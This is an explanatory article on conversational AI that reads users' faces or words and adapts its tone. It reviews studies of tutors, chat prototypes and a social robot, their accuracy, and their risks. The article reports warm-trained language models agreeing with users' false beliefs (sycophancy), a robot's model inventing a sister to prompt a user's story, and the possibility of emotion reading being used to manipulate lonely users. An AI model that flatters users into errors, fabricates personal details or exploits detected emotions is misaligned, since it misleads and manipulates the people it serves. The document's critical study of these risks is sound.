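# Risks of conversational AI that reads users' faces and adapts to their emotions

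## How conversational systems read a face and adjust their tone

An emotionally responsive system is a conversational system that infers a user's emotional state and changes what it says, or how it says it, in response. Some of these systems use a camera, while others work from the voice or from typed words alone. Collecting these signals is called affect sensing. The signals, and the labels and scores that software derives from them, are called affective data. A language model generates the replies from text and, in multimodal versions, from images or sound as well.

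*当AI开始捕捉人类情绪，多模态情感识别步入物理世界* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, describes products on show there, including a ring that tracks its wearer's emotional health and a tutoring agent that infers a learner's state from speech and adjusts its wording and pace to suit. The technology is still at an early stage, and noise in the exhibition hall made the readings less reliable.

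The vocabulary for describing faces is older than the software that reads them. In 1978 the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System, which built on work by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö and gave each visible facial movement a number. Ekman had argued since the late 1960s that a few basic emotions look the same on faces everywhere, and the lists of six or seven emotions in most current software come from that claim. Rosalind Picard's 1995 paper "Affective Computing" gave the engineering field its name, and her book of the same title followed in 1997.

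Ekman and Friesen's numbered facial movements are called action units (AUs). AU12 raises the corners of the lips, AU6 raises the cheeks, and AU4 lowers the brows. The codes record only movement, so assigning an emotion takes a further step. One common table maps AU6 and AU12 together to happiness, and AU1, AU4 and AU15 together to sadness. Many systems also use two scales, valence (from unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (from calm to activated). These scales capture differences in degree that a single emotion word misses, but they blur some distinctions, since anger and fear are both unpleasant and activated.

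### One exchange, step by step

In *Empathic Prompting*, Stacchio, Ubaldi and colleagues (2025) built a prototype whose every step can be inspected. The user types into an ordinary chat window while a camera films their face. A commercial program, Noldus FaceReader, scores the video for basic emotions, valence and arousal. Once a second, a small intermediary program picks the strongest emotion and sends it to a server. Because expressions change quickly, the server keeps the most frequent emotion label over a three-second window and averages valence and arousal. In early trials, people often kept a neutral face while reading or typing, and the most informative expression came around the time they finished a message.

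The language model then receives this reading along with the user's words. In the paper's example, a fictional user named Alex writes that a picture of poverty has stuck in their mind, although the rest of the day was fine. The attached reading is sadness, with an intensity of 0.6, valence of −0.4 and arousal of 0.3. The model has standing instructions to answer the words first and then set its tone by the numbers. It should use energetic, encouraging language when valence is above +0.6, a calm and reassuring tone when valence is below −0.6, and shorter sentences when arousal is high. If the face and words disagree, it should gently mention this and ask about it. In the sample reply, the model thanks Alex, remarks on "a touch of melancholy" and asks whether there is something about the image to explore.

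Alex's numbers fall between the rules' bands. A valence of −0.4 is too high for "low" and too low for "neutral", and an arousal of 0.3 just misses "low". The model therefore has to set its tone using the rule about mismatches and its own interpretation of the word "sadness", so handwritten rules like these leave much of the choice of tone to the model.

Then Alex reads the reply, and Alex's expression changes. Alex may look sadder because the chatbot has just mentioned sadness, or puzzled because the guess was wrong. The camera picks up the new expression, and the next prompt includes it. An early misreading could therefore produce an expression that appears to confirm it. Someone who hears that they look melancholy may well frown, and the label does not record whether the picture or the chatbot caused the frown. Stacchio and colleagues tried the system on five people, too few to show how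 often this happens.

Schuchert and Holz (2026) shortened the feedback loop in *Aura*, which can adapt its style within a single reply. The software converts webcam readings of seven emotions into estimates of four states: engaged, confused, frustrated or bored. If evidence of a state such as confusion persists, the system changes style at the next sentence boundary. It may offer an analogy or an example, acknowledge frustration, summarise, or use simpler words. To change style, Aura swaps in a small set of model weights trained for that style, rather than putting a label in the prompt.

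Twenty people used Aura to learn about easily confused concepts. They averaged 73 seconds per interaction with Aura, compared with 100 with the same underlying model without adaptation and 93 with GPT-4o, and did about equally well on the questions afterwards. The shorter times are weak evidence that Aura read faces correctly, because the study had no condition in which the system switched styles at random, and shorter, simpler text might account for much of the difference. The rules for choosing a style also came from 24,929 fictional tutoring sessions generated by GPT-4o.

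### What the language model receives

An emotion label, as in Empathic Prompting, is compact and easy to audit, but it hides uncertainty. A prompt that contains only "sadness, 0.6" omits the second most likely emotion and the facial movements behind the label.

A system can describe the user's facial muscle movements, called action units, in words and leave the language model to interpret them. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring*, Feng, Fleig and colleagues (2026) turned an AU12 score of 1.7 into the phrase "moderately smiles" and joined such phrases when several muscles moved. The advantage is that the language model has access to the conversation as well as the description, so it can connect knitted brows to the hard question just before them, whereas the face software has only the face to work from.

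The remaining option is to give a multimodal model the image itself. Feng and colleagues did this too, using a single frame because whole videos would have cost too much and taken too long. An image preserves more than any description does, including the room behind the user. But it leaves less to check afterwards, because there is no record of which facial features shaped the reply.

The Emotional AI Lab's *What is emotional AI?*, an overview of the field, points out that chatbots such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika infer emotion without measuring the body. They use what people write and, increasingly, voice and images. They need no separate emotion detector because the model has learned from a vast amount of human writing how people answer someone who writes "I'm fine, I suppose", and its developers have tuned it to be supportive. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in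 *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, against 56% for people. However, those tests are scored against an answer key, and a conversation with a user provides no such key for checking the model's inferences.

### What counts as the right answer

Researchers score a system's reading of a face against a reference answer called the ground truth. This can be the emotion an actor was told to show, the judgement of observers, or the person's own report of what they felt.

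The simplest way to get labelled photographs of emotions is to ask people to pose them. A researcher asks someone to look angry, takes a photograph and labels it as anger. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) used one such collection, FACES, as one of their tests in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*. It holds 2,052 photographs of 171 people posing six expressions. Posed expressions tend to be more exaggerated and stereotyped than spontaneous ones. *Self-Supervised Pretraining for Label-Efficient Facial Expression Recognition using Smart Glasses* (2026) makes this point about its own acted data and leaves open how well its high accuracy would carry over to daily life.

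Observers can judge unposed faces, but they don't always agree. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026), a review of 167 studies, reports that annotators of AffectNet, a widely used set of web images, agreed on only 60.7% of the images that two of them had labelled. The review uses "facial expression recognition" only for judging what a face displays, and treats inferring the person's emotional state as a separate task. Psychologists dispute how far a face reveals a feeling. A chatbot's remark about a user's melancholy is a claim about what the user feels, even if its software was tested only on identifying expressions.

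The person's own report is the only ground truth that concerns the feeling directly. It is also flawed, because people can struggle to name what they feel, and some play it down.

If a tired user's mouth droops at the corners, three annotators might label the face "sad". Software trained on labels like theirs would also output "sad" and be scored as correct, even though the user is only tired. Hallmen and colleagues tested an extreme case, in which there were no feelings to detect. Their main test used 2,500 computer-generated portraits, which four psychology experts had rated for 40 emotions. On the five emotions where the experts agreed most, eleven models averaged an agreement of 0.553 with individual experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between two experts was 0.468, so the models matched an expert's ratings more closely than a second expert did.

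The gap between what speakers feel and what others perceive can be measured when speakers rate their own emotions. In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) tested models trained on listeners' labels on unscripted monologues, using speech and transcripts but no faces. For arousal, the audio model's agreement with outside raters was 0.48, where 1 is perfect, but its agreement with the speakers' own ratings was 0.03. The outside raters' scores did not agree with the speakers' either. For valence, agreement with the speakers' ratings was higher, at around 0.3 for most models, and rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 where the content seemed to matter personally to the speaker.

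Written words show the same kind of mismatch. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer-service chats, reports that some messages seemed neutral to outside readers although their writers were annoyed. The numbers from text don't carry over to cameras, but the reason for the mismatch does. A model trained on outside observers' labels learns how a person comes across.

### How to read the scores

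Suppose a student is frustrated at 12 moments in a lesson. The software raises ten alarms, of which 8 are correct and 2 false, and it misses the other 4 moments. Precision is the share of alarms that were right, 8 out of 10, or 0.80. Recall is the share of real cases that the software caught, 8 out of 12, or 0.67. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.73

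It is high only when both false alarms and misses are few. Some papers multiply it by 100.

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it can make software that looks for rare things seem better than it is. If the lesson has 100 moments and the software rightly raises an alarm at 8 and rightly stays silent at 86, its accuracy is 94%. Software that never raised an alarm would be useless but would still reach 88%, because 88 of the moments called for no alarm. Chance level is the score expected from guessing, which is 12.5% with eight equally likely labels and 14.3% with seven.

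In *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 multimodal models on 11,072 face images. The best reached an accuracy of 61.55% and an F1 of about 45 out of 100. Most models scored above 80% on happiness, but nearly all failed on contempt. GPT-5's accuracy of 23% was above chance but overstated how well it detected expressions. Its F1 was only 7, because it tended to answer "neutral" whenever an image was blurry.

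Such figures also depend on the prompt and the training images. Hallmen and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash went from no agreement with the experts to an agreement score of 0.432 when only the prompt changed; the earlier prompt had required exactly 25 emotions for every face. Georgiou and colleagues cite a system that scored 92% on one set of faces after training on that set, and 76% after training on another.

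The 81% score on emotional intelligence tests looks less reassuring beside results based on people's own reports of their emotions. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts, consisting of text with or without images, and had the writers label their own emotions. Language models identified these emotions better than human readers did, but both did rather badly. Averaged over the emotions, the models had a precision of 0.38, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.40. Human readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race had an F1 of 0.32, and readers from other groups had 0.28.

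### Four separate concerns

The most obvious risk is that the system misreads a face. Schuchert and Holz warn that Aura may misjudge people with facial paralysis and people who show confusion differently from those in the training data. Better data helps, and so does phrasing the system's guess as a question.

An accurate reading of a user's emotions can still harm them if someone uses it against them. A sales assistant that correctly detects loneliness could time its offer for that moment, and more accurate detection would improve the timing. This is manipulation, which means influencing people by bypassing or exploiting their judgement, often covertly and often against their interests. The Emotional AI Lab mentions flattery, design that rewards engagement over wellbeing, and emotional data gathered over months of conversation.

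Users can become dependent on a system even if it reads them correctly, always responds kindly, and nobody intends harm. They may find it hard to cut down their use even as it displaces friendships and other activities. Text chatbots can also respond kindly, so studies of them are relevant to systems with cameras, but those studies cannot show whether a camera strengthens the attachment.

Reading people's emotions without their valid consent is wrong even if the reading is correct and the reply helps. Aura's participants had agreed in writing and knew about the sensing, yet none of them noticed the replies adapting, so people who hadn't been told would be unlikely to find out. They also couldn't tell from the chat window what happens to their affective data, which may or may not count as biometric data because legal definitions differ. Aura stores no video and works from momentary estimates,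 while Empathic Prompting logs every message with its emotion reading.

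## A language-model tutor that is told what the student's face is doing

Students who are confused by an explanation often say nothing. A human tutor can notice a frown and go back a step, but a chatbot that works from typed text can't see it. Feng and colleagues tried to address this by giving a language-model tutor a description of the student's face in words. Their system uses video of the face and the text of the conversation, but not the voice.

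### From muscle movements to a sentence

The software takes a clip of the student's face, usually two to five seconds long, and estimates how strongly each action unit is active in every frame, on a scale from 0 to 5. Feng and colleagues kept the eight action units they considered most robust and informative: AU1 (raising the inner brows), AU2 (raising the outer brows), AU4 (lowering the brows), AU5 (raising the upper eyelids), AU9 (wrinkling the nose), AU12 (raising the lip corners), AU15 (lowering the lip corners) and AU17 (raising the chin). They left out AU6, so the tutor's prompt can include a smile but not whether the cheeks rose with it.

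Faces differ at rest, so the software subtracts a personal baseline from each score. The baseline is the score that a fifth of that person's frames fall below. Without it, someone whose mouth naturally turns down would look gloomy in every clip. In a live lesson, the baseline would keep updating. If a student frowned almost the whole time, their baseline would rise, and the correction could remove the frown from the description.

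Next, the software takes the maximum of each action unit over the clip and converts it to words using fixed thresholds. A brow score (AU4) below 1.0 produces no words at all. From 1.0 to 1.6 it becomes "slightly knits eyebrows", from there to 2.8 "moderately", and above that "strongly". Smiles have the same cut-offs, while the eyelids have lower ones. The team settled on these numbers through discussion and by trying the software on themselves. In the paper's example, three action units pass their thresholds:

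| Action unit | Highest score in the clip | Band | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU4 | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.6 | slightly knits eyebrows |
| AU5 | 2.0 | 1.5 to 2.2 | moderately widens eyes |
| AU12 | 3.0 | above 2.8 | strongly smiles |

The tutor's prompt then begins with the information that the student "slightly knits eyebrows and moderately widens eyes and strongly smiles".

This student might be delighted by a surprising result, embarrassed at having missed something obvious, trying to look keen without understanding, or frustrated, since some people smile when they are frustrated. The movements may not have happened together, because the software takes the maximum of each one separately. A student who frowned, then opened their eyes wide, then grinned has probably just understood, while one who did all three at once may be confused but polite. The software would describe both students with the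 same sentence, so the language model has to use the conversation to choose between these readings.

The scores behind the words also vary in quality. Feng and colleagues compared them with a human expert's coding of people watching videos, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.84 for smiles but only 0.41 for a downturned mouth. The average over the eight action units was 0.58, higher than for the four other systems compared. A tutor should give more weight to "smiles" than to "downturns the mouth", but the wording doesn't indicate this.

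Missing information causes a similar problem. If a hand covers part of the face, or the head turns more than 30 degrees to the side, the software sets the affected scores to zero. This avoids false readings, but zero is also the score for a face that isn't moving. A student with their mouth against their fist could look much the same to the tutor as one listening calmly.

### Four tutors and a simulated student

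Feng and colleagues compared four versions of the tutor. One received only the text of the conversation. Another also received a random still from the student's video. The remaining two used the action units. One of these received the description in words, and the other received the still in which the face was most active overall. The researchers ran all four versions on GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

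GPT-5.1 played the student, so no real students took part. It worked through 320 school problems in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology. At each turn it chose a clip of a real person's face to show its reaction, and it usually stayed silent unless the tutor asked a question. The clips came from 320 volunteers who had recorded themselves imitating expressions such as knitted brows with wide-open eyes. Each conversation lasted five turns, and the tutor said one sentence per turn. Running the 320 problems with each of three language models produced 960 conversations.

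The tutor that received the description in words conducted all the lessons. At every turn, the researchers gave the other three versions the same conversation and collected the sentence each would have produced next. This makes the replies easy to compare. However, the other versions never conducted a lesson, so the experiment can't show whether a lesson goes differently over time when the tutor has information about the face.

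Five people then ranked the four replies at one turn from each of 100 conversations per language model, without knowing which version had written each reply. They judged the replies for clarity, for awareness of the state reflected in the student's face and, if the student had typed something, for their response to the words. GPT-5.1 also evaluated the replies, comparing them at every turn.

The table shows the human raters' preferences on the question about the face. The figures are effect sizes (Cohen's d), here the average preference divided by how much preferences varied from turn to turn. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. A negative number means raters preferred the version named second.

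| Language model | Worded description vs text only | Most active frame vs random frame | Worded description vs most active frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.13 | 1.36 | −0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 0.30 | −0.03 |

Raters preferred the tutor given a written description of the student's face to the text-only tutor on all three models, though the advantage ranged from small to very large. Whether words or a picture worked better depended on the model. Words add less input than a picture does. Feng and colleagues estimate that even a small image multiplies the input at each turn by between 1.3 and more than 6.

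The effect sizes somewhat overstate the result because they cover only the turns on which the raters' average showed a preference, between 47 and 72 of the 100 turns depending on the comparison. Preferences ran from −1 to +1, and for GPT-5.1 the worded description had an average advantage of 0.35 over text alone. If the other 40 turns were ties, the average over all 100 would be about 0.21. On the same assumption, Gemini's average would fall from 0.17 to about 0.09.

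A bigger problem is that the tutors had different instructions. Only the prompt for the two versions that used action units told the model to think carefully about the student's expression and "NEVER ignore" it. This hardly matters for the text-only tutor, which had no information about the student's face. But the random-frame tutor received a picture of the student without being told to use it. It may have done worse because of the picture, as Feng and colleagues conclude, or because of the missing instruction. The comparison between words and the most active frame is cleaner, because both versions had the same prompt.

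Attending to the student's face did not seem to make the tutor's explanations worse. Human raters found the tutor given a description of the face in words clearer than the text-only one for all three models, with effect sizes of 0.43, 0.45 and 0.27. For Gemini, though, the AI evaluator scored the text-only explanations higher. Its scores correlated only moderately with the human raters' scores, at 0.53 on the face question and 0.42 on clarity.

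### A reply that fits a face

The study had no ground truth about feelings, because nobody in it was trying to learn chemistry. The volunteers had moved their faces on request, and the "student" was a language model choosing from a list. The raters could judge only whether a reply fitted a face. If a tutor responds to knitted brows with "this step can be confusing", any rater who also takes knitted brows for confusion will score the reply well, even though a real student might have been squinting at small print.

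The choice of clips also made the task easier, because the researchers picked 25 expressions for their relevance to tutoring and to the action units that the software could estimate. Real students also yawn, talk to the person next to them and look out of the window. The raters also knew from their instructions that the project aimed to build more empathetic tutors that respond to facial expressions. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the faces were posed and the lessons simulated, and call for tests with real students that measure engagement and learning.

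The narrower but useful finding is that a line of text about the student's face is enough to change what a language model says, in a way that observers recognise as responsive. The study does not show that the student would welcome the change or benefit from it.

### Empathic Prompting with real users

Stacchio and colleagues did test their prototype, Empathic Prompting, with people in front of a camera, but it supports conversations about feelings, not lessons. It uses a commercial program, Noldus FaceReader, which outputs the names of emotions, whereas Feng's software outputs muscle movements. Earlier validation studies found FaceReader to be 88 to 89% accurate on controlled laboratory images. Stacchio and colleagues treated its output as correct and did not measure how accurate it was for their own users.

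This matters because the rule requires the model to ask about any mismatch between the face and the words. In one logged session, the user wrote in Italian that something moved them, and FaceReader reported anger with an intensity of 0.65. The researchers think the user had drawn their brows together in sympathy. The model tactfully referred to "underlying emotional tension" rather than accusing the user of anger, but this still put a mistaken reading into the conversation. The rule treats a mismatch as something to explore with the user and doesn't mention that the software could be wrong.

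Earlier in the same session, FaceReader reported a neutral face while the user typed something highly emotional. The model commented on the user's composure, and by the next turn FaceReader reported happiness. Stacchio and colleagues suggest that the comment released a suppressed emotion. A more ordinary explanation is that typing keeps the face still and people smile when a machine comments on their expression. The user was also a member of the team and knew how the system worked.

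The language model did not follow its instructions especially well either. Before the sessions, the team tested four models on 21 turns of conversation with invented emotion readings and had another model score the replies. The winner, a version of DeepSeek, scored 0.94 out of 1 for empathetic support but only 0.66 for following instructions, below the team's pass mark of 0.8. It took 23 seconds on average to reply, so the expression that prompted a reply could have passed well before the reply arrived.

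The sensing is designed to be unobtrusive. Users do nothing to start it, and a supervisor switches it on and off from a separate control panel that users don't see. The five testers had signed consent forms and were psychologists and researchers from the same laboratory, so they could agree or refuse much more easily than a pupil could. They understood the system well and found the chatbot friendly and intelligent, but gave low and scattered ratings when asked whether they felt relaxed rather than anxious. The study had no version without face readings to compare with, so it can't show whether the readings affected these ratings.

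### Does it help people learn?

Neither of these studies measured learning, so the best evidence comes from older tutoring programs. One of these, AutoTutor, discusses a difficult question with the student and compares the student's answers with the expected ones. In *A Time for Emoting*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2010) tested a version that also responded to boredom, confusion and frustration. Students often experience these states in lessons but rarely experience fear or disgust, which FaceReader looks for.

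The program inferred the student's state from the conversation, posture and facial features. It was right about half the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When it detected a negative state, it offered encouragement and blamed the material or itself, never the student. It might tell a confused student that "some of this material can be confusing" and to keep going. An animated character delivered the line with a matching facial expression and tone of voice. The hints and explanations were the same as in the ordinary version.

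The researchers randomly assigned 84 learners to one version or the other for two half-hour sessions on computer literacy. They measured how much of the possible improvement each person achieved:

learning gain = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

Someone who went from 40% to 70% would have a gain of 0.5, half of what was available to them.

Learners who started with little knowledge gained more from the emotion-sensitive tutor than from the ordinary one in the second session, with an effect size of 0.71. In the first session, the choice of tutor made no difference to them. They also did better with the emotion-sensitive tutor on related topics that neither tutor had taught. Learners who already knew more never benefited from it, and in the first session it was less effective for them than the ordinary tutor.

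The researchers concluded that encouragement helps only once a student has run into difficulties, and that confident students would rather get on with the content. The positive result rests on a small group, because splitting 84 people by prior knowledge and then by tutor leaves about 21 in each group. The clear advantage also appeared in only one of the two sessions.

The trial also can't show that detecting emotions produced its results. The ordinary tutor lacked both the detection and the encouragement, so encouragement at random moments might have worked as well. Forbes-Riley and Litman tested a similar possibility in 2011 with a spoken physics tutor that detected uncertainty from students' voices and words. Of their 72 learners, some received extra explanation when they sounded uncertain, some at random moments, and some not at all. The first group learned slightly more, but the difference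 was not statistically significant. Errors in detecting uncertainty had given the tutor fewer chances to adapt.

D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, in *I Feel Your Pain*, review this trial and several others, with mixed results. An animated companion for 61 children read their faces, posture, skin and grip on the mouse, and mirrored their expressions. It made no significant overall difference to frustration, motivation or perseverance. A tutor that used an eye tracker to notice wandering attention improved 48 learners' answers to questions that required deep reasoning. Students with high scholastic aptitude gained most from it, so the AutoTutor pattern of weaker students benefiting is not a general rule. The review's most consistent finding is that the benefit almost always depended on the learner or the lesson.

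The review also describes an experiment with 80 learners in which motivational messages did not improve learning, although the learners preferred the program that gave them. Preferences like those of Feng's raters are therefore a poor guide to learning. In two other experiments, with 63 and 76 learners, animated characters deliberately contradicted each other. The learners who were confused by this did substantially better on later tests, probably because they had to work through their confusion. A language-model tutor that simplifies its explanation as soon as a student's brows knit might remove the difficulty that would have helped the student learn.

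More recent evidence is limited. Aura, the 2026 system that changes style mid-reply, saved its 20 users time, but their scores stayed about the same.

### Sympathy and wrong answers

A tutor that responds to feelings will tend to sound warmer, and warmth can make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, retrained five language models from 2024 on 3,667 chatbot replies. GPT-4o had rewritten the replies to sound warmer, under instructions to keep their meaning and facts unchanged. They then compared each warm model with its original on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The study used only text.

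The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user also said they felt sad, but anger and happiness did not change it significantly. The warm models were also more likely to agree with users' mistakes. The gap was 11 points when users added a false belief to the question, and 12.1 points when they expressed an emotion as well. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down says they think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model sympathises and agrees.

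Ibrahim and colleagues checked for other causes. They retrained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. Shorter replies explained little of the gap. The warm models also kept their scores on a standard test of school mathematics, so they had not simply become less capable.

That last result is only partly reassuring about a mathematics tutor. The standard test presents a problem and asks for the answer, but a tutor more often faces a student who has already produced an answer, often a wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues note that their experiments may overstate the risk if people rarely combine emotion, personal disclosure and a factual question in one message. That combination is ordinary in tutoring, where a discouraged student may say "I think it's 12" and need to be told that it isn't.

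It is unclear how far the finding applies to tutors with cameras. Feng et al. and Stacchio et al. changed the prompt and did not retrain the model. When Ibrahim et al. asked for warmth through the prompt alone, the drop in accuracy was smaller and less consistent than with retraining, although it reached 14 points on one model when false beliefs were present. Users in that study also stated their sadness in words, whereas a camera system may insert "sadness" into the prompt when the student has not mentioned it. None of these studies tested whether such a label has the same effect. If it does, a tired student whose face is misread as sad might get a more agreeable and less accurate tutor.

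Feng's experiment was very unlikely to reveal this problem. The simulated student was mostly silent and had instructions never to explain anything, so it gave the tutor few mistakes to agree with. The raters judged clarity but not whether the tutor's statements were true, and they could skip a question if they didn't understand the problem. In a better test, students would state right and wrong answers, each paired with a sad or neutral face, and researchers would count how often the tutor corrected the wrong ones.

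Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models to be both warm and accurate, for example on conversations in which skilled therapists disagree kindly, but they don't know whether this would work. AutoTutor compared the student's answer with the expected one and gave its verdict before adding a sympathetic remark, so the sympathy could not alter the marking. A language model usually produces the verdict and the sympathy together. Developers could separate them by having another program check the answer and put the result in the prompt, next to the description of the face.

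## A robot that took concentration for disgust

The studies of the face-aware tutor and Empathic Prompting did not check the software's readings against what users said they felt. *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta et al., 2026) made that comparison during live conversations with a robot. The system read users' faces and words but not their tone of voice.

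Twenty people aged 22 to 90, with an average age of 55, each held two conversations of about five minutes with Sanbot Elf, a humanoid robot, in a laboratory. GPT-4 generated what the robot said. A researcher chose the topic, the role the robot would play (friend, expert or psychologist) and the emotion it should try to evoke. The conversations were otherwise unscripted.

In one conversation, the robot told a story about finding an old photograph of itself and its sister dressed as superheroes. It then asked the user, Ana, whether any of her family photos reminded her of something fun. Ana answered briefly at first, then described a trip to a theme park and said the roller coasters were great. The language model had made up the sister, presumably to encourage Ana to share a story of her own.

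### Two readings and a self-report

After each conversation, users marked what they had felt on a grid of valence and arousal, then named it in one word. The word could be attention or calmness as well as an emotion such as anger. Dragut and colleagues treated these 40 reports as the ground truth. Each word had to cover five minutes, so a moment of disgust in a conversation that ended happily would probably go unreported.

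A neural network called SilNet classified facial expressions using a fixed list of emotions. GPT-4 analyzed the words. Every three turns, it received the conversation with a separate prompt to identify the user's sentiment and "most notable emotion". It could name any emotion, and for Ana's theme-park story it named joy.

The face readings do not seem to have steered the conversation. The prompt behind the robot's lines had slots for the topic, the role and the target emotion, but none for a reading of the user's face, and the paper describes the robot's app as recording emotional states. GPT-4 could end the conversation once the user had felt the target emotion, but it had to judge that from the user's words. Keeping the face readings out of the prompt protected users from the camera's mistakes. In Empathic Prompting, each mistaken label would have gone into the next prompt.

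### What the two accuracies cover

SilNet's label matched the user's report in 23.8% of cases, against 16.7% for random guessing among six labels. The analysis of the words matched it in 45%. These percentages cover different sets of feelings, as the counts show:

| Feeling reported | Conversations | Words matched the report | Included in the face score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 14 | 12 | Yes |
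| Calmness | 9 | 2 | No |
| Attention | 8 | 1 | No |
| Sadness | 3 | 2 | Yes |
| Anger, fear or surprise | 3 | 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | 2 | 0 | No |
| Disgust | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Total | 40 | 18 | 21 of 40 |

Dragut and colleagues based the face score only on reports of feelings that SilNet had a label for, which were 21 of the 40. The face score of 23.8% is 5 correct answers out of those 21. The 45% score for words is 18 correct answers out of all 40.

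Five correct answers out of 21 are too few to show that SilNet did better than chance. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy, calculated with Wilson's method, runs from about 11% to 45% and includes the 16.7% expected by chance. Someone who rolled a die to choose each label would get at least five right about a quarter of the time. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the cases as independent although each person took part twice.

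On the same 21 cases, GPT-4's analysis of the words was right 15 times (71%), clearly better than the analysis of the face. But a program that always answered "happiness" would have been right 14 times. On the full set of 40 cases, GPT-4 was right 18 times, and the same program would again have been right 14 times.

Happiness was also unusually easy to detect in this experiment, because the robot was meant to evoke it in 22 of the 40 conversations. GPT-4 was prompted to concentrate on the user's responses, but it also received the robot's cheerful lines. The study supports trusting words over faces in this setting, but it offers little evidence of how well a language model would detect feelings that are less common or less openly expressed.

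### A serious face

SilNet labelled 14 of the 40 conversations as disgust and 11 as anger, a combined 62.5%. Only one user reported disgust. Of the eight users who reported attention, SilNet labelled five as disgusted.

Dragut and colleagues call this the "poker face" effect. People who are concentrating may furrow their brows or hold their faces still, particularly if they treat the conversation as a test or find talking to a machine unnatural. The users' other answers fit this explanation. They rated their satisfaction above 4 out of 5 but their energy at only about 2.5, and calm satisfaction may hardly show on a face.

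A separate experiment found the same error with a different robot and different face software. Yamamoto, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *Perception of Social Robots as Communication Partners in Healthcare for Older Adults*, filmed 35 people aged 70 or over while they talked to a robot and, separately, to a person. Reviewing the video, the researchers found that the software often labelled people's expressions "sad" or "disgust" while they were working out a question or thinking of an answer. People often lower their brows when they think hard, and software often classes this as negative. The researchers inferred the concentration from the video and did not ask people what they felt at those moments.

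Yamamoto's results also suggest that talking to a machine isn't what makes people look serious. The software labelled 14 people as happy for more than half of their conversation with the robot, and 13 for more than half of the one with the person. Negative labels took up less than a quarter of the time for 25 people with the robot and 23 with the person.

Yamamoto's software could label a face "neutral", but SilNet apparently could not. Its chance level of 16.7% implies six labels, and its score of 23.8% is only possible if the two users' reports of feeling neutral were among those excluded. SilNet therefore had to assign an emotion even to a still face. It labelled one of these two users "anger" and the other "disgust". The lack of a neutral label may therefore explain some of the "poker face" effect. Adding one would have helped with still faces, though perhaps not with furrowed ones.

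Age may also have contributed. Wang (2026), in *Faces or Models?*, tested five face models on the posed photographs in FACES. All five were 12 to 15 percentage points less accurate on people aged 69 to 80 than on people aged 19 to 31. The two models trained on AffectNet's web images labelled older people's neutral faces as sad or angry 62% of the time. On neutral faces, these two models were about 61 points less accurate for the older group than for the younger one, while the gap for human raters was 11 points.

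Gaya-Morey, Sanchez-Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the gap in FER*, found the same confusion in three other networks trained on AffectNet, which also mistook older people's sadness for disgust. Giving more weight to under-represented ages during training reduced the problem. For the best network, the gap in F1 between adults under 60 and older people fell from 0.09 to 0.04.

Two members of that team also worked on the robot study, which did not report accuracy by age, so it is unclear how many of the robot's errors came from older faces and how many from concentration. SilNet may not share this bias, because the errors in Wang's results depended on the training images. Models trained on a different set lost much less accuracy on older neutral faces but missed fear, disgust and anger instead.

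Some of SilNet's "disgust" labels may have been right for a moment. In the first round of conversations, the robot tried to evoke disgust five times and anger three times, and a user might wrinkle their nose at talk of a dead sheep before reporting attention at the end. But this can't explain all 25 labels of disgust or anger. The first round had only 20 conversations, so at least five of those labels came from the second round, when the robot always tried to evoke happiness and nobody reported a negative feeling.

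### A frightening story told calmly

GPT-4, which analysed the users' words, made a different kind of mistake. Dragut and colleagues found that it tended to report the emotion in a story as the speaker's present feeling. One user recalled an encounter in bear country, where they had ignored a warning and then run when they shouldn't have. Someone telling a story like this uses words such as "scared" even though the danger is long past and they may now find it funny. GPT-4 had similar trouble with nostalgia, because a user could miss their university friends and also enjoy remembering them.

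The wording of the prompt probably encouraged this. The prompt was for the "most notable emotion" in the user's responses, not the user's current feeling, and fear is a reasonable answer for a story about running from a bear. A better prompt would request the emotion in the story and the user's current feeling separately, and allow "unclear" for either. Dragut and colleagues did not test such a prompt, so it is uncertain how much it would help.

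Of the 22 conversations that GPT-4 got wrong, though, 16 were with users who reported attention, calmness or a neutral state. These states are hard to detect from what users say, because people seldom mention that they are paying attention, and a calm person may spend the whole conversation on a lively story. The face software also had no labels for these states. This is a serious gap in any system meant for lessons or everyday conversation, where people are calm and attentive much of the time.

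When a user's face stays serious for some time while their words are cheerful, Dragut and colleagues recommend that the robot ask an open question, such as how the user is finding the conversation. This is safer than mentioning the mismatch to the user, as in Empathic Prompting, because it doesn't tell an attentive person that they look disgusted.

### Feeling understood

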